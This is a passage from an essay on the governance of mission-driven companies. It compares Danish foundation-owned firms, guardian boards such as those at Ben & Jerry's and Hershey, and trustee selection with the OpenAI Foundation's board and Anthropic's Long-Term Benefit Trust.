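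Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 to find out why some foundations do better than others. They gave each company a score for the distance between the foundation and the business.

| Feature | The company scores a point if |
|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two people sit on both boards |
| Private co-owners | Outsiders own some of its shares, which are not listed |
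| Listing | Outsiders' shares trade on the stock exchange |
| Other companies | The foundation owns more than one company |
| Offices | The foundation has a different address |
| Charity | The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose |

The highest possible score is five, because a company can't have both listed and unlisted outside shares. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, an earlier version of the study, Hansmann and Thomsen called this quality "managerial distance". They think distance helps foundation directors see the company as an owner would. People who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards have to judge their own work, and may have grown attached to the managers or to past decisions.

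The companies earned an average annual return on assets of 5%. After adjustments for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the distance score was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies with high scores also replaced their chief executives more often, especially when profits were poor. Distance could plausibly raise profits in this way.

Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundations earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the others. Results were best when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. Companies that shared no directors with their foundations did worse than average, perhaps because the foundations knew too little about the business.

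Hansmann and Thomsen tested whether high profits led to high scores, since profitable companies might find it easier to list shares or pay for a separate office. They used 1998 data for the 84 companies with enough records. A high score in 1998 predicted high profits in 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict a high score later. They also argue that many founders had picked overlapping boards for reasons such as family and friendship, so the choice was close to random.

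This makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that distance improves performance. The relationship disappeared when each company was compared only with itself over time, perhaps because few companies changed their structure in five years. Board separation was only weakly significant after accounting for the other features, so the evidence is stronger for the features together than for any one of them.

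A 1988 Danish law let savings associations become companies owned by foundations, and required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on its bank's board too. Only 6 of the 17 that converted survived to 2009. Observers partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. Denmark dropped the requirement in 2011 and later discouraged majority overlap between the boards at other foundation-owned companies. The financial crisis also hurt many banks with ordinary owners, so the overlap can't have been the only cause.

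Neither of the large AI developers with a mission body falls in the range that did best. In May 2026, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, according to Fried and Reiter. After later appointments that year, nine of eleven do. None of Anthropic's trustees sits on its company board. If the Danish pattern held, OpenAI's nonprofit would be too close to the business and Anthropic's Trust too far from it. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, and distance might help a foundation notice that a chief executive is wasting money without helping it notice that a model is dangerous.

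### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can make investors give up profit for a mission. They argue that guardians can harm the investors and the mission at once. Directors who work for profit have a fairly clear measure of success, and investors can reward or replace them. Nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to base guardians' pay on it, and outsiders cannot easily remove them. Guardians may misjudge their own power, pursue a private cause, or care more about taking a stand than about whether it works.

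They can find only three companies where guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count Ben & Jerry's as a failure because its ice cream stayed on sale in Israel, and OpenAI as a failure because its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. They expect few other companies to copy the structure. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to found companies, and neither gave those companies guardians.

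Three companies is a very small sample, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. The Ben & Jerry's board went two decades without a public fight. Fried and Reiter also accept that, in the two failures, OpenAI's directors may simply have disliked Altman and the Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing their own politics. That would weaken the case that devotion to a mission caused the trouble, although unaccountable directors would still have caused it. Fried has also worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

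The damage to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter mention a fall of almost $10 billion in its market value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results around then. Gioino gives a larger figure, $20 billion to $26 billion, for the following months. A longer period leaves more time for other events to affect the price, so the larger figure isn't better evidence.

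In both cases the guardians failed because somebody else controlled what they needed to carry out their decision. The Ben & Jerry's directors could make an announcement, but Unilever was still able to give the business to Zinger. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they couldn't make his colleagues stay. More accountability to investors might have prevented these fights, as Fried and Reiter suggest, but mostly by making the directors less willing to put the mission first. Giving the directors more power, or a better understanding of how little power they had, might have served the mission better.

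Fried and Reiter don't think the success of Hershey or Novo Nordisk should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Hershey trust needs money for its school and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs money for research, so both benefit when their companies profit. This is a strong point, and it applies to most of the Danish evidence too. But pessimists don't have a large sample either, because none of those foundations shows how the people guarding a mission behave when it requires a loss.

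OpenAI is somewhere in between. Its Foundation has a large stake in the company, and the Foundation's directors can give the proceeds to causes they care about. Fried and Reiter accept that this reduces the directors' incentive to sacrifice profit. They doubt the current directors will do anything drastic soon, but worry about their successors in twenty years, whom nobody can predict now.

### Or too little?

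The more common worry is that guardians will give in to pressure for profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that a slide towards profit-seeking may be inevitable at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter summarise its argument about employees. An engineer with $4 million of stock loses $200,000 if a delayed release cuts the share price by 5%. The company can't operate without its employees, so thousands of them in that position can put more pressure on a board than a few trustees can.

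Investors and business partners can also apply pressure. A developer that needs new money every year has to keep satisfying the people who provide it, whether or not they can vote for directors. The people responsible for protecting the mission can abandon it gradually, without being ordered to, by approving one reasonable exception after another, each time because the company would otherwise fall behind.

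In February 2026 Anthropic relaxed one of its safety commitments, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. It had previously paused work on models that could be classed as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a model at least as good. This looks like drift, but it is defensible, because a pause may achieve little if everyone can already use a similar model from someone else. More generally, Fried and Reiter argue that companies without guardians will take up whatever projects the guarded ones abandon.

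The same board can do too much and then too little, as OpenAI's old board arguably did within a week. Directors or trustees who rarely use their power may also misjudge how others will react when they do. A stockholder override such as Anthropic's makes overreach less likely but inaction more likely.

I think the evidence better supports the drift argument in ordinary years, when the pressure is constant and the guardians have little to gain by resisting it.

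### Who chooses the trustees?

Most of these trusts and foundations choose their own new members. This keeps out investors and chief executives, and it lets a founder's purpose survive for generations. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that Danish foundation directors come to see themselves as the founder's heirs, which may explain why they work hard for little money. But because nobody else has a say, a self-electing group can also fill up with friends, or push out a critic as Tata's trustees did.

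A foundation's charter may guarantee a board seat for one of the founder's descendants. Danish law also lets employees elect up to a third of a foundation's directors, though they did so at only 21% of the foundations in the study. Employees would bring useful knowledge to an AI developer's trust, but many of them own stock and depend on the company's managers for promotion.

An outside institution can also choose a foundation's entire board, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does for the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. The academy has no obvious reason to care about short-term beer sales, and it doesn't need the brewery's managers to like its choices. A scientific academy could probably judge whether a candidate for an AI trust understood the technology, but it would have to watch for ties between its members and the developers.

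The Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company holds a special share in Thomson Reuters, the news and information company. The share lets it outvote other shareholders if someone threatens the independence of the news service, but it doesn't normally choose Thomson Reuters' directors. Its own trustees are selected by a nomination committee that mixes insiders and outsiders. The committee has included sitting trustees, judges from the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations. This gives people who know the job a role in choosing new trustees, while letting outsiders object if a sitting trustee proposes a friend.

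Even when outsiders appoint the trustees, someone must choose the academy's members or the judges who make the appointments. But those people have other jobs, which they didn't get by pleasing the company. A chief executive who wanted to influence the trustees would have to win over an institution that barely depends on the business, which is harder than winning over three or four trustees who elect one another.
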